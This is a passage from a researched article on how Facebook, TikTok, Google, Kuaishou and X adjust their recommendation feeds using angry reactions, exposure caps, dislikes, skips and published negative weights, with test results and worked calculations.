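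Other corrections seemed likely to reduce engagement more. In April 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but according to a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he didn't want to launch it if there was a material trade-off with MSI. MSI included the comments and reshares that infuriating posts attract, so a correction that successfully limited those posts could also lower MSI.

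Facebook's public explanations were more general. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". In 2021 Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a dedicated team to limit this. Facebook also argued in an internal memo that social media was not the primary cause of polarisation, since American polarisation had been rising for decades before it. That may be right, but a ranking formula can promote bad posts without being the main cause of polarisation.

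The documents are a partial record. Haugen shared more than 1,300 of them, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, and the published versions have redactions. Many are notes in which employees argue for a change, so they are better evidence of what staff believed and proposed than of how large any effect was. Reports based on them also differ in places. For example, Metz reports that an RSVP to an event was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put it in the 30-point group.

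### Anger at the post or at the news

If anger is most common on bad posts, Facebook could have given angry reactions a negative weight, so that each one counted against a post. But people also use the angry reaction on reports of a massacre or a corrupt official, and many of them would not want to see less of such news. A Facebook employee similarly argued in the internal debate that posts that generate anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes.

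*Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) examined reactions to 17,395 Facebook news posts about misfortune. "Sad" made up 27.9% of the reactions and "angry" 21.9%, which the study interprets as sorrow and moral outrage at the events. "Haha" made up 19.2% overall and 34.0% at right-leaning outlets, so a cheerful icon isn't a reliable sign of goodwill either. A Facebook employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

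Anger is also an unreliable sign of falsehood. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) compared tweets from 2020 and 2021 that supported misinformation with tweets that opposed it, and found the opposing ones slightly angrier. In random pairs with one tweet from each group, the opposing tweet scores higher on anger about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. The paper measured writers' anger, whereas Facebook had measured readers' reactions. Still, a rule against anger could easily penalise people who are correcting a false claim.

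Meta, Facebook's parent company, has studied this ambiguity. In *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) had annotators label about 820,000 Facebook posts by how they might make someone feel. They split anger into a constructive kind, caused by content that is infuriating but informative or socially valuable, and a destructive kind, caused by things like spam or toxic speech. These were among the labels annotators agreed on least. The angry reaction correlated with the anger labels at only 0.14 to 0.25, so it was weak evidence that a post was angering at all, let alone which kind of anger it caused.

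Zero can be a sensible weight for the angry reaction. Suppose a share s of angry users want less of what they saw and the rest want more. If each user in the first group counts as −1 and each in the second as +1, the average angry reaction is worth 1 − 2s, which is zero when s is a half. If s is 0.9 for spam and 0.1 for reports of injustice, the right weights are −0.8 and +0.8, so no single weight suits both.

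A negative weight would also be open to manipulation. Facebook's research had described political figures as "weaponizing" the angry reaction when it increased reach, and if it reduced reach, organised opponents could use it to bury a post. The drawback of a zero weight is that it only removes the angry reaction from the reinforcing loop. A user who is furious at a certain kind of post won't see fewer of them by pressing the button than by ignoring it.

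Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues instead avoided fixing the sign by hand. They trained a model to predict reactions, hides, reports and some of the annotators' labels, then fed what it had learned about each post into a second model that predicts how users would answer a survey about their preferences. In a 14-day test on more than 20 million users, the system reduced the visibility of rule-breaking content, such as misinformation and engagement bait, by more than 0.6% and increased likes by around 0.4%. These gains are small, and the researchers left the annotators' anger labels out of training because they had no good way to tell which individual users had felt angry. The test therefore supports learning from reactions in context, but it doesn't show that Facebook can separate the two kinds of anger.

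### What Meta discloses now

In October 2021 a Facebook spokesperson said the weight of the angry reaction was still zero. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta announced that it was publishing the main signals and predictions behind the feed. According to an undated list on Meta's Transparency Center, which covers posts from friends, groups and Pages that a user follows, predicted angry reactions now reduce a post's distribution. Predicted hides and reports do the same, much as they do in X's published formula. Hides and reports are less ambiguous than angry reactions, since few people would hide a post if they wanted to see more like it.

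It is unclear whether an angry reaction now lowers a post's position overall. The same list includes the chance that a user will interact by "liking, reacting or commenting" among the predictions that Meta tends to use most. If this covers angry reactions, the gain from this prediction could offset the loss from the other, and Meta doesn't publish the weights that would show the net effect. The list also includes the chance that a user will comment, without distinguishing praise from protest.

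Meta's more recent disclosures don't show whether it still uses angry reactions to demote posts. Meta updated two descriptions of its ranking systems on 24 June 2026. *Facebook Feed AI system* mentions predictions of whether a user will scroll past a post, and *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* mentions predicted clicks on the "X" that dismisses one. Neither mentions angry reactions, but both list only some of the significant predictions.

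## Facebook's test of demoting content for heavily exposed users

A platform can correct its feed using users' objections, such as angry reactions, hides and reports, or by counting what it has shown them. Facebook tested the second approach on people whose video recommendations contained a lot of borderline nudity. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports the test and a model of how such content builds up.

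### How a mild interest grows

In the model, each item has a fixed list of numbers, x, for features such as its genre or how likely it is to contain nudity. The user has a list u of the same length, which is the system's estimate of how much they value each feature. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score s. The system then converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item:

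σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance and a score of 0.5 gives 62%. The system picks items at random, with chances proportional to e^(βs). If β is small, the feed is close to a random sample of the catalogue. If β is very large, the user sees only the top-scoring item.

After each reaction, the system adjusts u to reduce its prediction error. The user changes as well. Their real chance of liking an item is

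π = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced. The factor α, which equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift r(s) strengthens whatever leaning a user already has, for or against. It is largest for moderate leanings and fades for strong ones, because someone with a firm opinion has little left to change.

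Suppose γ is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the real chance is 79%. The system gets more likes than predicted and raises the score, which makes similar items more common in the feed. The user's real preference then rises above the new prediction, and the cycle repeats. With a single item and full-sized updates, a predicted chance of 52% grows to 78% after ten updates and 84% after twenty.

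Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the catalogue is varied enough to cover every feature, preferences can settle only when u is zero, meaning the user has no leanings. This resting point is unstable because any other u gets longer with every update. But the growth becomes very slow. At a score of 2, the real chance of a like is only half a percentage point above the prediction. The researchers leave open how fast preferences diverge.

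(It also states that, with suitably standardised features, every item's score moves away from zero. The proof works only if there are as many features as items, which no large catalogue satisfies. Otherwise an item the user slightly likes can become one they slightly dislike.)

The instability follows almost directly from the assumptions. If γ is 0, the predictions are correct and nothing moves, while any larger γ makes users drift. In Mariano and Frasca's model, users' own beliefs pull them back towards their earlier tastes, but nothing does so here. Users also find content only through recommendations. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme content, whereas studies of real users suggest that people mostly reach it by other routes, such as links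 from other websites. So the model explains how a feed could amplify a preference, but not how often this happens.

### Removing items or slowing the learning

Kalimeris and colleagues ran simulations with 100,000 invented items and with real ratings of films and songs. Preferences diverged in all of them, and recommendations concentrated on items close to the user's initial taste. They concentrated faster when β was higher.

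The researchers then made a small fraction of the items problematic and simulated users who were already inclined towards them. Removing most of these items for everybody was one possible remedy, but even when only 0.1% of the catalogue was problematic, the chance that an interested user would see such an item kept rising. Ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led users to them. This suggests that a platform can report a very low overall rate of bad content while a few people see a lot of it.

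The second remedy was to make the system learn more slowly from each user's reactions, either by shrinking its updates over time or by using smaller updates for features the user already seemed to value highly. Both kept the simulated feeds more varied. Slower learning weakens the reinforcing loop but doesn't reverse its effect on users. It would presumably also make the system slower to adapt when someone's interests had really changed.

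### The live test

Changing the learning process was impractical in Facebook's live video recommender, so Kalimeris and colleagues changed the ranking scores. A classifier estimated the probability that each video contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. If such videos averaged more than 25% of what a user saw over a week, Facebook multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1 in that user's later sessions. A borderline video then ranked above a non-borderline video only if its original score was more than ten times as high. The researchers chose the factor after examining how scores were distributed. The same check would have helped in Facebook's main feed, where some posts stayed at the top after their scores were halved.

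The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups. Both groups initially saw about the same amount of borderline content. The treatment group then saw progressively less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% in the treatment group, though Facebook gave the increase as 2% in its own summary.

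Surprisingly, overriding a ranking based on predicted engagement raised engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues infer that seeing so many borderline videos had been a bad experience for users. Alternatively, people may watch such videos but be reluctant to like or comment on them where others might notice. Replacing the videos would then produce more interactions even if people spent less time watching.

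The paper doesn't report watch time, which would help to separate these explanations. It also doesn't report how often people came back, how satisfied they were, or whether their interest in borderline videos had faded by the end. The last omission matters most for the theory, because if the interest remained, the feed would probably return to its old state once the demotion stopped. Three weeks is also too short for a ranking change to show its full effect.

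### A correction that needs no complaints

The rule is negative feedback in the strict sense. It has a target (at most 25% borderline videos), a sensor (the classifier's count of what the user saw), a response that lowers exposure (the tenfold cut) and a delay of about a week.

Users could flag videos as problematic, but the demotion didn't depend on these flags. This avoids the weakness of dislikes in the drift example, where users rarely rejected videos once their tastes had moved towards the feed. A count of exposure still detects the deviation when a user watches every video to the end and enjoys it.

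In November 2026, Meta made sexually suggestive and violent content less visible in Instagram's recommendations in India from accounts that users don't follow (The New Indian Express, *Instagram fine-tunes recommendation systems in India to curb sexually suggestive, violent content*, 2026). Unlike Facebook's test, this measure appears to apply regardless of how much of the content a user has already seen, so it involves no feedback.

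Facebook's rule was either on or off, so a user with 26% exposure got the same demotion as one with 90%. The paper doesn't say whether the demotion ended when exposure fell. Suppose it did, and that the feed picks videos in proportion to their scores. A user whose feed would otherwise be 40% borderline would drop to about 6% under the tenfold cut, then return to 40% when the rule switched off. Keeping the borderline videos' scores halved would hold this user at 25%, so a cut that grew gradually as exposure rose above the threshold should work better.

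A fixed demotion can also become too weak to counteract the feedback loop. In the model with β = 1, a rise of 2.3 in the borderline items' scores relative to other items' scores cancels a tenfold demotion.

### The limit and the classifier

The paper explains the choice of 0.1 but not the choice of 25%. Some affected users may have been adults who liked these videos and would have objected to losing them. Nothing in the paper suggests that Facebook asked them before setting the limit.

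A company that sets its own target can also limit the size of the correction. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites internal documents showing that TikTok's leadership initially required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5%. If excessive use needed a larger reduction, the tools would have failed to correct it even when they worked as intended.

The classifier's accuracy matters as much as the limit. If it recognises only 60% of borderline videos and makes no other mistakes, the true share of borderline videos has to exceed about 42% before the measured share passes 25%. Mislabelling harmless videos as borderline would demote them. The feed might also replace demoted videos with ones just below the classifier's threshold, much like the bridge items in the simulations. Nudity is relatively easy to define, but it would be much harder to separate a video that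 deepens someone's sadness from one that helps them cope with it.

The engagement gain comes from one category of content on one platform, and apparently only from users who had been seeing a lot of that content. Demoting political outrage could easily reduce engagement.

### Limits on repeated content for teenagers

Several platforms have since introduced limits on repeated content, mostly for teenagers, but they have published very little about the effects.

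TikTok ran the largest known test. In late 2021 it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. Tubefilter (2026) quotes TikTok's explanation that such content "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential company document showing that TikTok withheld this safeguard from 10% of its US users, or about 15 million people. One purpose was to measure the safeguard's effect on the number of daily users. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the test ran for up to a year.

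Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, was in the group without the safeguard. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that almost 10% broke its rules and another 73% broke none but had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles. A single case can't establish what the safeguard would have changed, but it shows how concentrated a feed could become without one, and that perfect enforcement of the content rules would have removed only a small part of what he saw.

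Comparing the two groups could show how well the safeguard worked and how much it reduced use, but the results aren't public. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal requested them in a U.S. Senate letter (2026). TikTok has described the test as routine and says it has since refined its testing.

Facebook's test, like any controlled test, left some people without the protection, but TikTok's control group was about 400 times as large as Facebook's. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors. TikTok's own document recommended keeping such groups below 1% of users and ending tests after seven days. Those limits would expose far fewer people, but a seven-day test would probably miss most of a loop that builds over weeks, and Facebook's rule needed a week of data to identify which users to treat.

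YouTube's limits cover videos that compare physical features, idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, or show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube said that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they see repeated messages about ideal standards. Galvin (2024) reported the extension to Europe in *YouTube will begin limiting access to fitness videos for European teens*, and YouTube says the limits now apply to teenagers worldwide. YouTube doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the limits' effect.

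Instagram began a similar test in 2026. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), the test limits how many posts on subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety a teenager sees "in one go". Engadget's *Instagram tests new limits* connects the test to long-standing criticism that Instagram leads young users into "rabbit holes". Meta gives no results for this test. Its announcement says that teenagers saw 68% less mature content on Instagram than on a competitor, but that figure concerns a separate filter on what they can see at all.

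There is more evidence about limits on total time, and it suggests that weak limits do little. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that a default prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' use by only about 1.5 minutes, and that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. Chapman and Steinberg report that often fewer than 2% of minors used key safety tools, such as screen-time controls and break reminders. *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a study that found more than half of 86 such features broken, buried or missing.

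Meta's proposed settlement with US states in August 2026 may lead to a stronger cap. The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, which a teenager couldn't change without a parent's approval. Messaging and long videos wouldn't count towards the limit. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) adds that the default would fall to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. An independent auditor would monitor compliance, so Meta would no longer be alone in judging whether its correction worked.

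A time limit doesn't change the mix of videos, so two hours of a feed as concentrated as Chase Nasca's would still comply with it. The settlement would also require Meta to offer teenagers a feed without algorithmic personalisation, which would break the reinforcing loop for those who chose it. Few minors use other optional tools, so most teenagers probably wouldn't choose this feed.

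## Google and Kuaishou: training recommenders on dislikes and skips

Google and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, changed how their recommenders learn from dislikes and skips, whereas Facebook's exposure limit did not rely on such feedback. Google and Kuaishou both found that people then rejected fewer recommendations, and in several tests people also used the platform more.

### Why positive examples are not enough

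A retrieval model usually learns to predict the next item a user will respond to well. Each training example pairs a user's history with a label, which is one item they clicked or watched for a long time. Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the label a high probability. A disliked item is never a label, so the loss penalises recommending it no more than recommending any of the millions of items the user never saw.

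Disliked items often resemble liked ones, which is why the system recommended them. Reversing the model's predictions of what a user will like doesn't identify what they will dislike. *CoNRec* (2026), which uses language models to predict dislikes, points out that a missing positive reaction usually means indifference rather than aversion.

Platforms have often used dislikes only in the later stages of recommendation. X's published formula, for example, applies them at ranking. But ranking can only reorder the candidates it receives, so if retrieval keeps supplying videos like the one a user has just rejected, some may still be recommended.

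### A loss for items to avoid

In Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Google's model gives each item a score s and turns the scores into probabilities. An item's probability p is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all items. The usual loss for a positive label is −log p. For a rejected item, Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss, −log(1 − p). The total is

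L = −Σ r · log(p) − Σ w · log(1 − p)

where the first sum covers positive labels, the second covers negative ones, and r and w are weights.

A simpler option would be to keep −log p and give rejected items a negative weight. With a weight of −1, the loss becomes log p, which also falls as p falls. The two losses differ in their gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with p, which determines how strongly training pushes p down.

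| Loss for a rejected item | Gradient | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p (negative weight) | 1/p | 2 | 1,000 |
| −log(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p) | 2 | 1.001 |

The two gradients are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.001, the model almost never recommends the item, yet the negative weight gives a gradient of 1,000, while the new loss gives one close to 1. The gradient from the negative weight grows without limit as p approaches zero.

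However, training changes p only by changing the scores, and when p is small, it barely changes with its score s. Multiplying each gradient by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with s, gives the push on the score. This is 1 − p for the negative weight and p for the new loss, or 0.999 and 0.001 when p is 0.001. The negative weight's push is therefore finite, but it never fades, so training can keep lowering the loss forever by driving the score down. The new loss pushes less as the item becomes less likely, as a good corrective loop should.

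However, the new loss is weak when p is small, and most probabilities are tiny in a huge catalogue. With equal weights, a dislike at p = 0.001 would lower an item's score only about a thousandth as much as a click would raise it. In training, Google's model compares each item with a sample of the catalogue, which makes the probabilities larger. The choice of w still matters a lot. Wang and colleagues suggest tuning it to the strength of the signal, how common it is, and how large its loss is compared with the loss for positive labels, but they don't publish their values.

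### What changed for Google's users

Google tested the training loss on a short-form content platform with billions of users. Using dislikes both as inputs in the user's history and as training labels reduced the dislike rate on the homepage by 2.44%. Using them only as inputs reduced it by 0.34%, which was not statistically significant. Removing disliked items from the history reduced it by 0.84%. Using dislikes as both inputs and labels also reduced repeat dislikes of the same creator by 9.60%.

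Dismissals are better evidence of success than the dislike rate, because the model was trained on dislikes but not on dismissals. The number of users who dismissed items fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%, so a smaller audience can't explain most of the drop.

In the platform's immersive feed, the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of the same creator by 7.10%. Google also used a model to estimate whether people were satisfied with what they consumed. Satisfied consumption did not change, and unsatisfied consumption fell by 0.35%. Later stages of the system were already responding to dislikes, so these figures measure the effect of the new loss on top of existing corrections.

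Google then used skips as negative labels in the immersive feed. Overall enjoyment rose by 0.40% and the diversity of recommendations by 0.88%, while repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. The paper doesn't explain how Google measured enjoyment, so the 0.40% rise is hard to interpret.

### Measuring the response to a single dislike

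Logs alone can't show how strongly a recommender responds to a dislike, because someone who dislikes a video may also change their behaviour in other ways. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the dislike using simulated users. Each user behaved randomly through 49 recommended items, and the simulation then split into two branches at the 50th. The user watched that item for the same long time in both branches but then disliked it in only one, so only the dislike could explain a difference in the next recommendations.

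The researchers ran this 2,000 times and counted how many of the next recommendations belonged to the same content cluster as the 50th item. A dislike did not change the original model's recommendations. Similar recommendations fell by 22.7% when dislikes were only an input, and by 60.8% when they were also training labels. Recommendations from the same creator fell by 22.8% and 64.1%, respectively. If 20 of the next 100 candidates would otherwise have come from that creator, a dislike would cut them to about 15 when used only as an input and to about 7 when also used as a label.

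The 22.7% result shows that a model can learn something about dislikes from positive labels alone, presumably because people who disliked one kind of item later enjoyed other kinds. Adding negative labels trained the model directly to avoid the disliked kind.

These percentages measure the loop's gain almost directly, but only at the next step, so they don't show whether the effect would last for another 50 items. They also measure the retrieval model's output, whereas outside tests of YouTube's buttons measure what users are shown.

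Despite such a strong response, the homepage dislike rate fell by only 2.44%, partly because it includes people's first dislike of each kind of content, which no response to earlier dislikes can prevent. Later stages had probably also been removing some of the similar items already.

### Rare dislikes and ambiguous skips

A strong response to each dislike achieves little if people seldom press the button. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from 27,000 Kuaishou users in spring 2022. Only about 29% used "Do not recommend" or "Report", both of which took several taps. Among those who used either option, 60% rejected fewer than one video in 1,000, and more than 95% fewer than one in 100. About 8% of those who used either option later saw a video that they had already rejected.

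Watch time can't substitute for explicit rejections. De Toni and colleagues found that people watched about the same proportion of a video whether or not they rejected it. They still suggest treating very short views as an early warning, but their comparison gives little reason to expect short views to identify the videos people reject.

Skips are much more common than dislikes. In *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that skips were about as common on Kuaishou as views long enough to count as positive. Recommenders often train on randomly chosen unseen items as negative examples. When the researchers mixed skipped videos in with these, the model's predictions became less accurate.

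The skipped videos often belonged to the same narrow category as videos the user had watched around the same time. Someone who skips a cooking video may like cooking but dislike the presenter, or may have seen enough recipes for one evening. Pan and colleagues therefore divided each user's interests into smaller parts, so that a skip could count against one aspect of a video rather than the whole category. This improved predictions on data from two platforms.

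Google's success with skips is consistent with the earlier failure. Google measured what people did when given different recommendations, while Pan and colleagues tested predictions on past data. The usual tests on past data can miss the benefit of negative signals. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) explains that they can give the same score to a model that often places disliked items near the top and to one that avoids them. It proposes measuring how often a model ranks an item the user liked above one they disliked.

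### Kuaishou's skip system

*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou put skips into its live ranking system. A view of under three seconds counts as a skip, which is negative. A view is positive if it lasts longer than those of half the other people who watched the same video, and more strongly positive if it lasts longer than those of 60% of them. The model takes a user's labelled history as input and predicts all three outcomes for each candidate video. The ranking formula then gives the predicted skip a negative weight.

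In a seven-day test on 5% of users, time in the app rose by about 0.15% and use of the "reduce similar videos" option fell by 0.25%. Use of the option fell by 2.18% on the two-column page, but by only 0.09% on the single-column page. In a satisfaction survey, the ratio of positive to negative answers rose by 1.06%. Among recently registered users, the change in time spent went from −0.03% on the first day to +0.28% on the last, so an even shorter test could have missed the benefit.

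The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skips, because the researchers created the baseline by removing the whole component that read the marked history, including its positive marks. They also followed more than 600,000 users for six months and found that those who gave more negative feedback got more varied recommendations. This is a correlation, and people who reject more videos may have broader tastes to begin with.

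A fixed time limit can also work badly for some users. Pinterest gave a negative weight to very short close-up views of its posts, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Shorter limits produced too few labels and longer ones added noise, so the company first tried a one-second limit for all users. Overall figures improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement declined among people outside its core users, presumably because their short views meant something different.

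### How much a dislike should count

*HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses videos for push notifications, and it publishes the system's training rewards, which is rare. A proper play adds 2 points and a like or comment adds 1, while a short play subtracts 2, a dislike 5 and a report 10. An angry comment therefore still counts in a video's favour, as it did at Facebook.

A dislike has two and a half times the weight of a short play, but short plays can easily have more total influence if they are much more frequent. Suppose 23.7% of recommendations lead to a quick skip and 0.61% to a dislike, the rates on one Chinese news service. Over 1,000 recommendations, the skips would contribute −474 points and the dislikes about −30, giving the ambiguous signal roughly 16 times the influence of the clear one. A dislike would have to subtract about 78 points for the two to balance, and then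 a single mistaken tap could outweigh dozens of good plays.

Weights also don't limit how much unwanted content a user gets. De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that does, by discarding candidates that score below a threshold. It raises the threshold until the share of unwanted items in past data, plus a small allowance for sampling error, is within a chosen limit. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the measured share must be about 0.9% or less. The filter fills any gaps with videos the user has already watched without rejecting.

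This gives the correction an explicit target. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future cases resemble past ones. They might not, because a recommender could change people's behaviour. Successful filtering can also remove the evidence needed to revise it. *CoNRec* notes that current systems typically filter out disliked items permanently, so users can't react to them differently later.

### Why top-ranked videos still annoy people

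A video can match a user's interests and still be a bad recommendation. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a 36-year-old woman who watches videos about food and animals. The recommender showed her a video of rabbits being barbecued outdoors, which closely matched her history, and she said it made her uncomfortable. Recommending fewer food videos overall would have been the wrong response.

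The researchers collected seven days of data from about 10,000 users of Tencent News, including roughly 1,000 cases in which users explained a dislike. Explicit signals made up only about 0.3% of interactions. The stated reasons fell into three groups: negative events, vulgarity or conflicting values; dull content; and disturbing images. Users watched less than 30% of a video far more often than they explained a dislike. For these cases, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to infer the reason, and people checked its labels.

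Chen and colleagues then built a system in which one model describes the user, another analyses the video, and a third predicts the user's reaction. In a live test, the system removed candidate videos that it predicted users would reject. The average share of each video watched rose from 47.6% to 53.8%, quick skips fell from 23.7% to 14.3%, and dislikes fell from 0.61% to 0.35%.

These are much larger changes than Google's, but the evidence is weaker. The test covered "selected users" over a few days, and the paper doesn't report how many users there were or give any margin of error. In offline tests, users had skipped only about 40% of the videos that the system expected them to skip. If the live filter was similarly imprecise, it removed many videos that people would have watched.

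### Newer systems at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has since begun replacing its separate retrieval and ranking stages with a generative recommender, which produces the code for the next video piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the recommender learns from users' reactions. A video that ranks in the top quarter for watch time, after adjusting for the video's length and the user's habits, gets +1. A disliked video gets −1 however long the user watched it. Everything else gets 0, so ordinary skips have no direct effect in this part of the training.

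Kuaishou's engineers had the same 1/p problem as Google and solved it by limiting the gradient for a disliked video to that of −log(1 − p). In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced another source of instability to the common practice of multiplying each update by the ratio between an item's current probability and its probability when the system selected it. If the probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05, the ratio is 50, and a dislike can push on the score almost 50 times as hard as at a ratio of 1. A few such cases can dominate training. Under the limited gradient, the push would be about 0.05. In tests on public datasets, the method trained more stably than its rivals and was competitive in accuracy.

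In Kuaishou's main app, training on user reactions raised time in the app by 0.17% but reduced comments by 5.0% when the examples came only from the older recommender. When the examples included the new system's own recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.23% and comments rose by 6.4%. A model apparently learns more from reactions to its own recommendations. However, the reward came mainly from watch time, so these tests can't show how much the dislikes contributed.

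Kuaishou also gets more information from each dislike by asking viewers for their reasons. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asks some viewers of the company's live streams what they like or dislike. The survey collected 1.9 million answers between February and August 2026, and Kuaishou kept about 188,000 of them. A model trained on the kept answers now writes likely reasons for liking or disliking each of 10 million streamers.

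When a user dislikes a streamer, the ranking system can then count that dislike against other streamers with similar faults, such as aggressive selling, including ones the user has never seen. In a test on 1% of traffic, dislikes fell by 8.16% and reports by 0.44%, while seven-day retention rose by 0.03%. The reasons describe what viewers in general dislike about a streamer, so the system can still be wrong about why a particular person objected. The survey also appears only after ten seconds of viewing, and the most annoyed viewers may have left by then.

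### Fewer rejections and more use

Training on negative signals often made these systems better at holding attention. Google's skip labels increased the number of people active for an hour or more a day, and Kuaishou's skip system increased time in the app. A participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their feeds, similarly said that marking posts "Not interested" made the feed more diverse and encouraged people to spend more time on the platform.

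The not-to-recommend loss compares items with each other and has no term that penalises longer viewing. Removing a bad video makes room for a better one, which gives the user a reason to keep watching.

In the drift example, if skips and dislikes made the feed match a user's current interest exactly, the feed would stop adding to the drift, but it wouldn't return the user to their earlier interests.

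Results from real feeds are more mixed. Training on skip labels slightly increased diversity at Google, which may counteract some narrowing. In a separate test of the complete OneRec-V2 system, likes, comments, follows and shares rose by 10% to 29%, but views of new videos fell by 45% in Kuaishou's main app and 37% in its lighter version. Recommendations also became more tightly clustered. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival training method, attributes a collapse in diversity to the way OneRec-V2 limits gradients. The live test can't confirm this because it changed the whole system at once.

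At Google, dislike labels slightly reduced the number of homepage viewers and cut unsatisfied consumption without increasing satisfied consumption, so they may have removed a little unwanted use. Skip labels have a clearer commercial appeal because they increased use. That increase isn't necessarily bad, since Google's measure of enjoyment also rose, but Google doesn't report asking people who used the platform for more than an hour a day whether they wanted to spend that much time on it.

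## X's published formula: weighing predicted blocks and reports against likes

Google and Kuaishou have published results from training on rejections, but few of the weights they used. X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights, so anyone can calculate how likely a report must be to cancel out a post's predicted likes and replies.

X's main feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) explains in the notes to its code that each post's score is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions, which one model estimates from the user's history of likes, replies and other activity. Four of the actions are rejections and have negative weights: clicking "Not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code as it stood in August 2026, adds that a few thousand posts enter this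 process, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the screen.

### How the weights have changed

Twitter first released part of its ranking code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reported that the formula gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report −369, with a single term of −74 for "not interested" and similar reactions. The institute welcomed the large penalties because they let people improve their feeds by spending a little time on negative feedback. It also warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already revised the file once. An early reading, CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 reposts, or 54 likes, while the version that Epstein and colleagues cite values a reply at up to 27 likes.

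X published new code in January 2026, built around a model derived from the chatbot Grok. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists the model's predictions, including those for the four kinds of rejection. In the May release, helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* counts 15 positive and 4 negative predictions. X released the working weights only on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

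X has kept adjusting them. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copied link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August. By December, a mute had a weight of −58.8 and a block had a weight of −31.2. A block is usually the more drastic step, so the weights don't reflect how serious each rejection is.

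Between August and December, X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times, by 29% in all. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* reported one of the intermediate values, 53.07, in November. But the weight of a like rose by 42% over the same months, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, and the penalty for a report fell from 468 times to about 331. The "not interested" penalty did get stronger relative to the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20.

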